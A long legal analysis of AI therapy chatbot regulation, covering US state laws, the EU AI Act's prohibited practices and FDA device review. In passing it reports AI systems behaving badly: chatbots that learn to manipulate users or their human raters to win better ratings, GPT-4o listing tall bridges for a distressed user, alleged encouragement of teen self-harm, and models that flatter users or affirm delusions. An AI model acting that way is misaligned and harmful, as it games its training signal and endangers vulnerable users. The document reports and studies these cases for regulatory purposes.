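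Warnings about harm are riskier, as a series of suits over social media shows. Minnesota passed a law requiring platforms, starting in July 2026, to show all users a mental health warning and information about crisis resources (Brown, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning law faces First Amendment suit*). In its complaint, NetChoice (2026) cites *Chiles* and notes that a federal court blocked a similar Colorado warning for minors in 2025, a ruling now on appeal. MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026) quotes NetChoice's argument that social media's effect on mental health is a "highly controversial" topic, which would put the warning outside *Zauderer*.

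The group has also challenged social media warnings in larger states. *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) reports a challenge to California's warnings, and *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced one to New York's on November 13. A ruling in the Minnesota case that addresses the crisis information separately from the warning would be especially useful to states with companion laws.

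California's companion law requires operators to say that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which a company could call a disputed opinion. If a state required the warning about a chatbot's limits that Zhang and colleagues tested, a company could cite trial results to argue that it is also contestable. A state may therefore find it easier to require only a notice that a chatbot is AI than a warning that might help users more.

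Whether a reporting duty survives a free speech challenge depends on what the company has to report. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. The trial court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The ruling is mildly encouraging for laws that require operators to count their referrals, since a count, like information about training data, is factual. A risk assessment is closer to an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. SB 1119, the state's 2026 chatbot law for children, also requires risk assessments, so companies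 could try the same argument against it.

### Rules on what a chatbot may say

Rules on professional titles are the restrictions on a chatbot's words most likely to survive a free speech challenge, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud or misleading advertising. Pennsylvania can punish a false claim to be a licensed psychiatrist however judges interpret *Chiles*. Tennessee's law is vulnerable only where it would stop a company from truthfully advertising that its AI can do what a mental health professional does.

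Rules against harmful replies are harder to classify. Oregon requires operators to prevent their chatbots from encouraging self-harm but lets the chatbots discourage it, which is literally a distinction between viewpoints. Jackson used a similar rule, that a doctor may not encourage a patient to commit suicide, as an example of viewpoint regulation that states must be able to enforce. A judge would very likely uphold Oregon's rule, given the danger of self-harm. New York's new law for minors is less certain to survive a challenge. It forbids a chatbot to suggest to a child that it has emotions but lets it deny having them, so a company could argue that the state has taken a side on an open question.

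States have had some success defending laws that protect children. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, ruled for Ohio on its law restricting minors' use of social media. A post from the technology blog Techdirt, collected in *Netchoice stories* (Masnick and Gellis), criticizes the judges for relying on horror stories and ignoring evidence that social media's effects on children are more mixed. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports new challenges to children's online laws in those two states, so results may differ by region until the Supreme Court takes a case.

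### The federal order and preemption in Congress

State AI laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge these laws. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, and refer them to the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Under the order, states with such laws could also lose some broadband funding.

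An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The order also told officials to draft a federal statute that would override conflicting state laws, except those that protect child safety. That exception limits only the proposed statute, so the task force could still sue over a law that protects children, though such a suit would be politically difficult. The therapy bans and New York's companion law also apply to adults, so the exception might cover them only in part or not at all.

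The Justice Department's first prominent move was against a different type of law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which covers AI used in employment and other areas. xAI sued to block it in April 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's law was the only state law that Trump's order had singled out, according to Axios.

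According to AI Law Wiki (2026), an order then paused enforcement of the law, and in May legislators introduced a bill that would remove its mandatory bias audits and disclosures and delay the law until January 2027. A lawsuit can therefore push a state toward a weaker law without a final judgment.

The equal protection argument would be little use against a therapy ban, which does not require AI to treat groups of people differently. xAI's claim that Colorado burdened interstate commerce applies more readily, since chatbot companies operate nationally. But in 2023 the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Illinois similarly regulates what companies offer to its own residents, and a company can comply by turning away new users there, as the therapy app Ash has done. A conflict with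 federal law is more plausible for a product that has passed the FDA's strictest review, because Congress has limited the extra requirements states can impose on such devices, and Illinois and Nevada do not exempt them.

Congress could remove this uncertainty by passing a law that overrides the state laws, but it has repeatedly declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, congressional leaders left a similar measure out of the annual defense bill. The administration published a legislative framework in March 2026, but Congress does not appear to have passed a law since then that broadly overrides state AI laws. The therapy bans and companion laws therefore remain enforceable unless a court blocks them.

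## The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) uses both bans and duties. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices. A longer list covers high-risk systems, including AI that screens job applicants or assists judges. Companies may sell these systems if they meet duties such as risk management and human oversight. Most chatbots outside these two lists are subject only to a disclosure duty under Article 50, and most AI is subject to no duties under the Act.

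### What Article 5 prohibits

The first eight prohibitions took effect on February 2, 2025, and two more followed on December 2, 2026. The table draws on the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that added the last two.

| Practice | When the Act prohibits it | Main exception |
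|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | If it distorts their behavior and significant harm is likely | None |
| Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | If it distorts their behavior and significant harm is likely | None |
| Scoring people on their behavior or personality | If the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | None |
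| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | If based solely on profiling or personality | Support for a human assessment based on facts |
| Scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | If used to build a facial recognition database | None |
| Inferring emotions | At work and in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Categorizing people by biometric data | To infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Labeling lawfully acquired data |
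| Identifying people remotely in real time | In public places, for law enforcement | Searches for certain victims and suspects; serious threats |
| Generating intimate images of identifiable people | If the system is built for it or lacks adequate safeguards | The person's explicit consent |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | If the system is built for it or lacks adequate safeguards | Lawful work such as criminal investigation |

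None of these entries bans AI from acting as a therapist, doctor, teacher or judge. Most prohibit a practice only in a particular setting, such as a workplace, or only if it has a particular effect, such as significant harm. The rule on predicting crime comes closest to a role ban. AI may not assess someone's risk of offending based on their personality alone, but it may help a human assess facts linked to a crime. Illinois similarly lets AI draft a treatment plan that a therapist then reviews.

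A company that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching most of the Act's other duties is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a prohibited practice and €300 million for breaching one of those other duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. By comparison, Illinois's maximum is $10,000 per violation.

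The Commission argues that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

### The same emotion detector in four places

The ban on emotion recognition shows how much the setting can matter. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025), which welcomes the addition.

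In the Commission's view, software that infers from a person's face or voice that they are happy, angry, sad or bored is performing emotion recognition, but software that only detects a smile is not. Tiredness and pain count as physical states rather than emotions, so an alarm that alerts a drowsy truck driver falls outside the ban.

An employer may not use software to track its staff's moods. The ban also protects job applicants and people on probation. An employer may use such software in training only if the results do not reach personnel managers or affect anyone's job. The medical exception covers certified medical devices used for therapy and tools that assist autistic employees, but not software that looks for burnout or depression among the staff. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft. A factory could use the software to detect high stress in workers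 who handle dangerous chemicals, but it could not use the readings to judge their work.

A school may not use emotion-recognition software to measure whether students are paying attention or to assess applicants. It may track students' eye movements during an online exam to catch cheating, as long as the software does not also infer anxiety. A language app that reads its users' emotions is lawful if people choose to use it, but not if a school requires it.

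A psychiatrist may use emotion-recognition software while examining a patient in a clinic, because the patient is neither at work nor at school. The camera might also record a nurse, who is at work there. The Commission accepts this if the software does not target staff and the clinic ensures that it does not harm them. Illinois, by contrast, forbids therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions.

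A shop may use emotion-recognition software on its customers, for example to choose which advertisement they see or to spot someone who may be about to commit a robbery, but it may not use the software to check whether its cashiers are happy.

The software is a high-risk system in the clinic and the shop, but the duties for such systems do not apply until December 2, 2027. Until then, the Act mainly requires the clinic and shop to tell people that they are using the software, although data protection law also applies.

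The Act's preamble gives two reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in education. The first is that the science is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, but this objection applies equally to software used on shop customers. The second is the imbalance of power at work and in education, which better explains why the ban is limited to those settings. An employee who objects to the camera may lose a job, while a customer can leave. This second reason would still hold if the software became accurate.

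The Commission's interpretation leaves out some monitoring that raises the same concern. Article 5's ban on inferring emotions does not mention biometric data, but the Commission applies it only to inferences from such data, which include faces, voices and typing rhythm. An employer could therefore use AI to look for resentment in employees' emails without breaking this rule. However, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban more broadly. Member states may also pass stricter laws to protect workers.

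### Where a therapy chatbot fits

Neither Article 5 nor the high-risk list mentions therapy. A company may offer an AI therapist in the EU, and its obligations depend on how the chatbot influences people and what the company claims it is for.

The ban on manipulation applies only if an AI system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must then do something they would not otherwise have done, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if nobody intends the harm. The Commission notes that a chatbot may learn to manipulate people from its training data, or because manipulating the people who rate its replies earns it better ratings.

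One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water, causing someone to have a heart attack. Another is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent on it and may drive some to suicidal behavior.

Many dangerous replies would not meet these conditions. When GPT-4o listed tall bridges for someone who had just lost their job, the information was dangerous but not manipulative. A chatbot that tells the woman who has felt worthless for weeks to stop taking her antidepressant gives her bad advice, though perhaps without using a manipulative technique.

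The Commission is inclined to excuse a model's accidental false statements if the company has warned users and added safeguards. It is less lenient if the company intends the system for a sensitive field such as health. A product sold as therapy may therefore get less leeway than ChatGPT for the same false reply.

The Commission does not regard a chatbot's incidental manipulation as a violation if the company took appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. For chatbot companies, the ban on manipulation therefore works much like a duty of reasonable care with an unusually high fine. It is a standard in Kaplow's terms, and much easier to satisfy than the test in AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

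The ban on exploiting vulnerability could reach some cases that the manipulation ban would miss, because it doesn't require proof that the AI impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. It protects everyone under 18. If chatbots encouraged Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine to harm themselves, as their parents allege, similar conduct in the EU might violate the ban.

For adults, the Commission gives the example of a therapy chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Disability here means a long-term impairment, so someone with chronic depression might qualify, but someone who has felt worthless for a few weeks might not. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can experience it. That limits the use of the vulnerability ban against companion chatbots, since loneliness is an obvious reason to want one, although the manipulation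 ban can still protect lonely people.

A company's claims largely determine whether its chatbot is high-risk under the AI Act. EU device law, like its American counterpart, covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating a disease, and usually requires an outside body to assess it before sale. If an AI product needs that assessment, the AI Act classifies it as high-risk. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would normally be high-risk, while one sold for self-care probably would not, so changing the label can help a company avoid stricter rules in Europe, as it can in Illinois.

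Companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties for medical devices until August 2, 2028. Even then, a product already on the market is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Replacing the underlying language model would presumably count as a significant change, so few chatbots will likely keep the exemption for long. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which of these duties it will limit on the grounds that device law already provides equal protection. For now, patients who use an AI therapy product depend mainly on the device assessment for protection.

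ChatGPT is harder to classify because OpenAI offers it for almost any purpose. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a "grey zone" in which general-purpose chatbots that respond to people in crisis may avoid assessment before launch. The Omnibus did not add these chatbots to the high-risk list. The Commission has since published draft guidelines on high-risk classification (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*), but guidelines can only interpret the list.

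Unless such a chatbot manipulates or exploits its users, the Act's clearest requirement for the conversation is disclosure. Under Article 50, companies must design chatbots so that people learn, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act does not require the repeated reminders that New York does. The disclosure duty has applied since August 2, 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the Omnibus gave companies four extra months to start marking AI-generated content from existing products but did not extend the deadline for this notice.

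Article 50 also does not require companies to detect suicidal users or refer them to a hotline. A company could face a fine of 7% of its turnover if its chatbot manipulated someone into self-harm, but it would probably owe nothing under the Act if the chatbot ignored a user who plainly said they intended to die. The company might still be liable for the harm under other laws.

A company that voluntarily adds crisis detection may face different duties depending on how the detector works. Under the Commission's definition, software that looks for suicidal thoughts in a user's words is not emotion recognition, but software that detects despair in the user's voice probably is, which would make it a high-risk system from December 2027. This could discourage companies from using voice to detect a crisis, even if doing so identifies people whose words show no sign of one.

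### Enforcement and criticism

National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since August 2, 2025, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system Article 5 does not prohibit may still be unlawful under other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation.

The Omnibus centralizes some of the Act's enforcement by giving the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole authority over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. That would include ChatGPT. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, turn its promises to improve into legally binding commitments, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. A therapy app built on another company's model would normally remain under national supervision,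 as would a chatbot that is a medical device. Different regulators may therefore oversee two products that respond identically to a suicidal user. A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of a violation can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will.

Some critics find Article 5 too vague. heise online's *AI Act in practice* reports that the article's undefined terms leave companies and public bodies unsure which practices it prohibits. The guidelines help, but the Commission still calls for case-by-case assessment, as does Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis that separates the article's absolute prohibitions from its relative ones, instead points out how little the article restricts.

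Both criticisms of the ban on manipulation are fair. Conditions such as "significant harm" keep ordinary persuasion lawful, but they also exclude many harmful conversations and leave companies unsure whether the ban covers the rest. The ban on scraping facial images is much clearer because it doesn't require proof that anyone was harmed.

### How the list can change

Once a year, the Commission must consider whether the prohibitions in Article 5 and the high-risk list should be amended, and report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission can amend the high-risk list itself unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period, usually three months, but adding or removing a prohibition requires a new law.

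The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on November 19, 2025, to make the AI Act simpler to apply. Parliament and the Council signed the final version on July 8, 2026. It entered into force on July 27, and its two new prohibitions took effect on December 2.

The same law postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and by a year, to August 2028, for products such as medical devices. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A ban does not need most of this preparation. The first prohibitions took effect almost three years before any high-risk duties will, so a practice that narrowly avoids Article 5 can remain lightly regulated for a long time.

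The two new prohibitions ban some apps outright and require safeguards in others. A company may not offer an app whose purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A company whose image generator has other purposes breaks the law only if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the Omnibus's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Companies will therefore have to meet a higher standard as safeguards improve, even if the law is not amended. They must also correct misuse that they observe or that people report to them.

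This avoids the main difficulty with AB 1064, because a company does not have to prove that its model is incapable of harm. The preamble states that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability. It also describes the prohibitions as justified, "closely tailored" limits on freedom of expression, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. American states would have to make a similar argument for their therapy bans under strict scrutiny.

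A legislature could try the same design for AI therapy. Nevada already forbids companies to offer systems "specifically programmed" for mental health care, which resembles the part that bans systems by their purpose. The other part would cover ChatGPT by requiring safeguards against giving therapy. But while an image generator should never produce abuse material, some people benefit when a general-purpose chatbot helps them through a bad night. A safeguard that stopped all such conversations would also end that help, so lawmakers would first have to decide which replies to prevent.

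## How the FDA treats generative AI as a medical device

Role bans and the EU's prohibited practices stay in force until legislators amend them. Where US device law requires premarket authorization, by contrast, a product is off the market only until its maker gives the FDA enough evidence. The maker may then sell it under conditions, and no legislature has to act when a product improves. Jacobson, who developed Therabot, found this route to market missing in Illinois. No company has yet completed it with a generative AI product for mental health.

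### Intended use and the wellness exemption

A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) applies this definition to digital products for psychiatric conditions, including those that improve a patient's access to mental health professionals. Officials can infer this intent from a product's design and how it is sold, but the maker's claims are usually the clearest evidence.

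A company can avoid FDA review in two main ways. Since 2016, federal law has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, if the software is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA also uses "enforcement discretion", choosing not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products, including general wellness products, even if they might technically be devices. The FDA could therefore treat the same chatbot very differently depending on how the company describes it.

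| What the maker claims | Likely status |
|---|---|
| It helps users relax and sleep better | Wellness product, with no FDA review if the risk is low |
| It reminds people with diagnosed depression to practice coping skills | Possibly a device, but one the FDA chooses not to review |
| It treats major depressive disorder | Device that needs authorization |
| It answers questions on any subject | Probably not a device |

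The woman who has felt worthless for weeks could get the same reply in all four cases.

Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the therapy app Ash, told an FDA advisory committee that generative AI wellness products can remain low-risk under the existing rules. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Hull said that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them and that they must pair it with professional care. Yet the study of Ash that company staff co-wrote measured changes in depression and anxiety, as a study of a treatment would.

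Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, told the committee that the line between wellness tools and devices is flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. She has a point, since a maker decides on the intended use before it knows who will use the product.

### Risk classes, De Novo and special controls

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, and most need no review. Class II covers moderate-risk products, and most need only a 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Class III covers high-risk products such as pacemakers, which need premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. Motivista, a prescription app for symptoms of schizophrenia such as loss of motivation, received a 510(k)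 clearance in 2026 for use alongside a clinician's care, as Kuntz (2026) reports in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*.

A device with no equivalent on the market falls into Class III automatically, even if its risk is modest. The maker can use the De Novo route to ask the FDA to move the device to Class I or II by showing that certain controls would keep it reasonably safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category of device, and makers of similar devices can then seek 510(k) clearance by comparing their products with the first one.

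The FDA calls the conditions for a Class II category special controls. For existing digital therapies that supplement usual care and do not use AI, they include software validation, hazard analysis, labeling requirements and well-controlled clinical trials. Special controls are a kind of duty rule, but the FDA writes them after examining a real product. The first company to get an AI therapist through De Novo would pay for much of the evidence behind the rules its competitors then follow.

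Zuckerman argued that 510(k) review is unsuitable for AI mental health tools and that De Novo or premarket approval should require randomized trials. One reason to agree is that two chatbots can have the same purpose and similar test scores but behave differently with a user who has delusions.

Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned the committee that companies might use FDA authorization to shield themselves from lawsuits by people they harm. Premarket approval does block many state lawsuits over a device's safety under a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, but 510(k) clearance generally does not.

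### What the FDA has authorized

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 authorizations when Moen (2026) checked it on September 29 for *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, an article on the website of the app Veisund. None was for a generative AI product for a mental health condition. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device center, said the same in November 2025, when the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because it finds devices mainly by searching their summaries for AI-related terms. But a company with the first authorized AI therapist would almost certainly publicize the authorization.

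Generative AI has apparently entered other parts of medicine. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes an UpDoc product, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions under a clinician's supervision. However, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, a consulting firm for device makers, gives the clearance number, so its account is probably right.

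The therapy chatbot Woebot shut down its app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the closure was largely due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and that regulators had not worked out how to handle language models. Other commercial problems may also have contributed. Woebot's prewritten replies were far easier to check than ChatGPT's, but a company that makes no medical claims avoids the cost of meeting those requirements, even if its users ask for the same help.

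### The committee's scenarios

The FDA convened its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting was not about broadly available AI tools, which include the chatbots most people use.

The FDA asked the committee to imagine an adult with major depressive disorder who is often tearful under stress and has always refused therapy, but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes a therapy device built on a large language model, which the patient uses alone at home. In the scenario, the manufacturer then wants to widen the device's market.

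| Version of the device | The committee's response |
|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, but needs strong trials and close monitoring |
| Over the counter, for people already diagnosed | Conceivable for mild cases, with proof of diagnosis and evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Much riskier; would have to match clinicians' diagnoses and rule out other illnesses |
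| Over the counter, for several conditions related to sadness | The highest risk, needing very strong evidence |
| For patients aged 21 or younger | Needs large pediatric trials and continuous clinician oversight; strong discomfort with any use without a clinician |

The committee worried about diagnosis because sadness can have many causes. It wanted a clinician to examine the patient before prescribing the device, since drug use or a metabolic disorder can produce psychiatric symptoms that conversation will not cure.

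The committee's advice on trials would rule out a design like that of the first Therabot trial. Members wanted a better comparison than a waiting list, and fewer exclusions so that participants resemble real patients. They also wanted trials to measure how well patients function in daily life and how often the device misses danger signs. Testing would start under clinicians' oversight and proceed in stages. After release, the maker would watch for overuse, worsening performance and gradual drift into uses the FDA had not authorized.

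Members also wanted the label to state that the user is talking to AI, but they doubted that disclosure alone would do much. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders cannot overcome people's tendency to trust a machine, so regulators may have to limit what such systems do.

Jacobson disagreed with part of this cautious approach, warning against authorizing devices only for a single diagnosis or only on prescription, because patients often have several disorders at once. A chatbot authorized for depression will inevitably have users who are also anxious or have an eating disorder. The committee's worry about products for many conditions makes sense when the AI makes the diagnosis, but less so when a clinician has already examined the patient, because a device that had to ignore everything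 except depression might give worse care.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device center published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper covering all of medicine, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and formal policy could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance came only years after a 2021 action plan.

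The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: information that does not direct the user, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. For seriousness, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy rates low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain rates high. Similarly, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acts alone in both cases.

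The FDA would not treat a chatbot's recommendation as less directive because it included "talk to your doctor." It would also judge a conversation by where it could realistically lead, because an exchange that begins with general information can turn into instructions. That would cover the shift Madad described in conversations with caregivers. The FDA would also count sending too many people to the emergency room as a harm, whereas the companion chatbot laws don't penalize operators for referring too many users.

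Therapy is hard to place on the first axis. Giving information ranks as less independent than taking action, but in talk therapy the words are the treatment. A chatbot that guides a depressed patient through an exercise could count as giving information, directing an action or treating the patient autonomously. The FDA would have to choose among these, and the evidence it required would depend on its choice.

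### Testing a device like a clinician

Device reviewers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. The paper acknowledges that generative AI may have too many of both for this to be practical (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It suggests an approach based on how the medical profession evaluates clinicians, who qualify without being tested on every case they might see.

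The first stage, which the paper calls benchmarking, resembles a board exam. Innolitics lists ten areas of testing, chosen to suit each device. They include recognizing an emergency, staying within the device's purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, admitting uncertainty, asking good follow-up questions and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. A device that refuses too much would also score lower. The FDA would test the finished product as patients would use it, not the underlying language model. This matters because Benson and colleagues found that giving a model a fictional character to play can sharply reduce its referrals.

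The second stage, clinical confirmation, corresponds to supervised practice. The options range from testing the device on past patients' messages to running a full randomized trial. In between, the device could run silently alongside clinicians or talk to trained actors. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA might compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice."

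Comparing AI therapy with the median therapist would give it a standard it could meet, which Illinois's ban does not. But a device could match the median therapist on an average day and still make mistakes no therapist would make, so the comparison would also need to cover the device's worst replies.

The paper suggests that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterward. The maker would repeat the benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of real conversations and look for declining performance. In mental health, monitoring a widely used product might reveal rare harms that small trials miss. But early users would bear the risk, and reading conversations would not reveal what happened to people who stopped writing.

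Abrams told the 2025 committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Innolitics strongly favors moving some evaluation to after release, which would save its clients money. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that earlier FDA guidance also allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps in evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept such data in practice.

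### Objections to the paper

The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but objects to using them as new risk classes. Congress has already defined the risk classes, and Covington points out that the paper does not explain how the axes relate to them.

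The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on each axis. Without them, it argues, two makers could describe similar products differently, and a sharp jump in requirements would encourage companies to design around the boundary rather than reduce the risk. Intended use already gives chatbot companies that incentive. The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" because it might imply that a device has general, humanlike ability. It would rather test devices on specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent help.

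Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the FDA has traditionally regulated medical products, while states license the people who practice medicine. A device that interviews, diagnoses and treats patients is a medical product that also does some of a clinician's work, and requiring it to pass a test modeled on clinicians' exams resembles licensing.

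The FDA can answer that a product is a device because it treats disease, and that it would be odd if one escaped review by doing more of the treatment itself. That answer seems strong for premarket testing, but it is less clear that the agency could impose every kind of continuing supervision that a licensing board can. Lenz thinks the proposals for monitoring after release may need new legal authority, while those for testing beforehand seem to fit existing processes. The paper deliberately leaves the issue open. Since 2024, courts have also been less willing to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

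Even with full authority over devices, the FDA would have to decide which chatbots are devices. The discussion paper does not settle that, so it gives OpenAI little reason to seek authorization for ChatGPT.

### Approving updates in advance

A significant change to an authorized device normally requires a new FDA submission, which suits a pacemaker better than software that changes every few weeks. A predetermined change control plan reduces this burden. The maker submits the plan with its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would allow a release. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. For example, the maker of software that finds strokes on brain scans could retrain it on more scans, as long as its accuracy stayed above an agreed level.

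Such plans work well when the maker knows what it will change. A company that builds a therapy app on someone else's language model may not know, because the model's developer decides when to update it. In its paper, the FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates. A contract could require advance notice or let the maker keep using an old version, but keeping an old version only postpones the problem because AI companies eventually retire their models.

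Repeated testing can solve part of the problem. Suppose an authorized chatbot misses 1 in 100 crises and a new model would miss 3 in 100 (both rates are invented). The change control plan requires 300 scripted crisis conversations and rejects the update if the new model misses more than 6. The worse model would still pass about one time in five. With 1,000 conversations and a limit of 18 misses, it would pass only about one time in a hundred, and a model as good as the old one would almost never fail. Software can easily run 1,000 conversations, so a change control plan could handle this kind of failure well.

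The plan cannot catch failures that nobody thought to write a test for. A new model might handle every crisis message correctly but flatter users more, or come to affirm a user's delusion over several weeks. Describing the change as "replace the model with its successor" does not explain how it would affect patients. Jacobson suggested that developers evaluate their systems continually while the FDA audits how they do it, which would be more practical than approving each update. Zuckerman replied to similar proposals that an understaffed agency could hardly keep up.

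The discussion paper also suggests voluntary master files, in which a model's developer would confidentially give the FDA details such as the model's known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could cite the file in their own applications. The paper notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information, since they can sell their models without it.

Change control plans could therefore suit a specialized therapy product whose maker controls when the model changes. They fit ChatGPT poorly because OpenAI adds new abilities that serve many purposes, and a plan for treating depression could not have listed them all in advance.

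### A pilot that lets patients in before authorization

The FDA is already trying a version of the trade between early evidence and later monitoring. Its TEMPO pilot lets selected companies offer digital devices that the agency has not authorized within ACCESS, a Medicare program that began in July 2026 and pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency may decline to enforce its authorization requirement for these devices during the pilot. The agency may also waive its rules on informed consent and ethics board review.

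The pilot covers four clinical areas, one of which is depression and anxiety, with room for about ten manufacturers in each. A device must support clinician-supervised outpatient care and must not pose a potential serious risk. The FDA expects companies to collect data on how patients fare, report harms and eventually apply for authorization. The ordinary rules still apply outside ACCESS.

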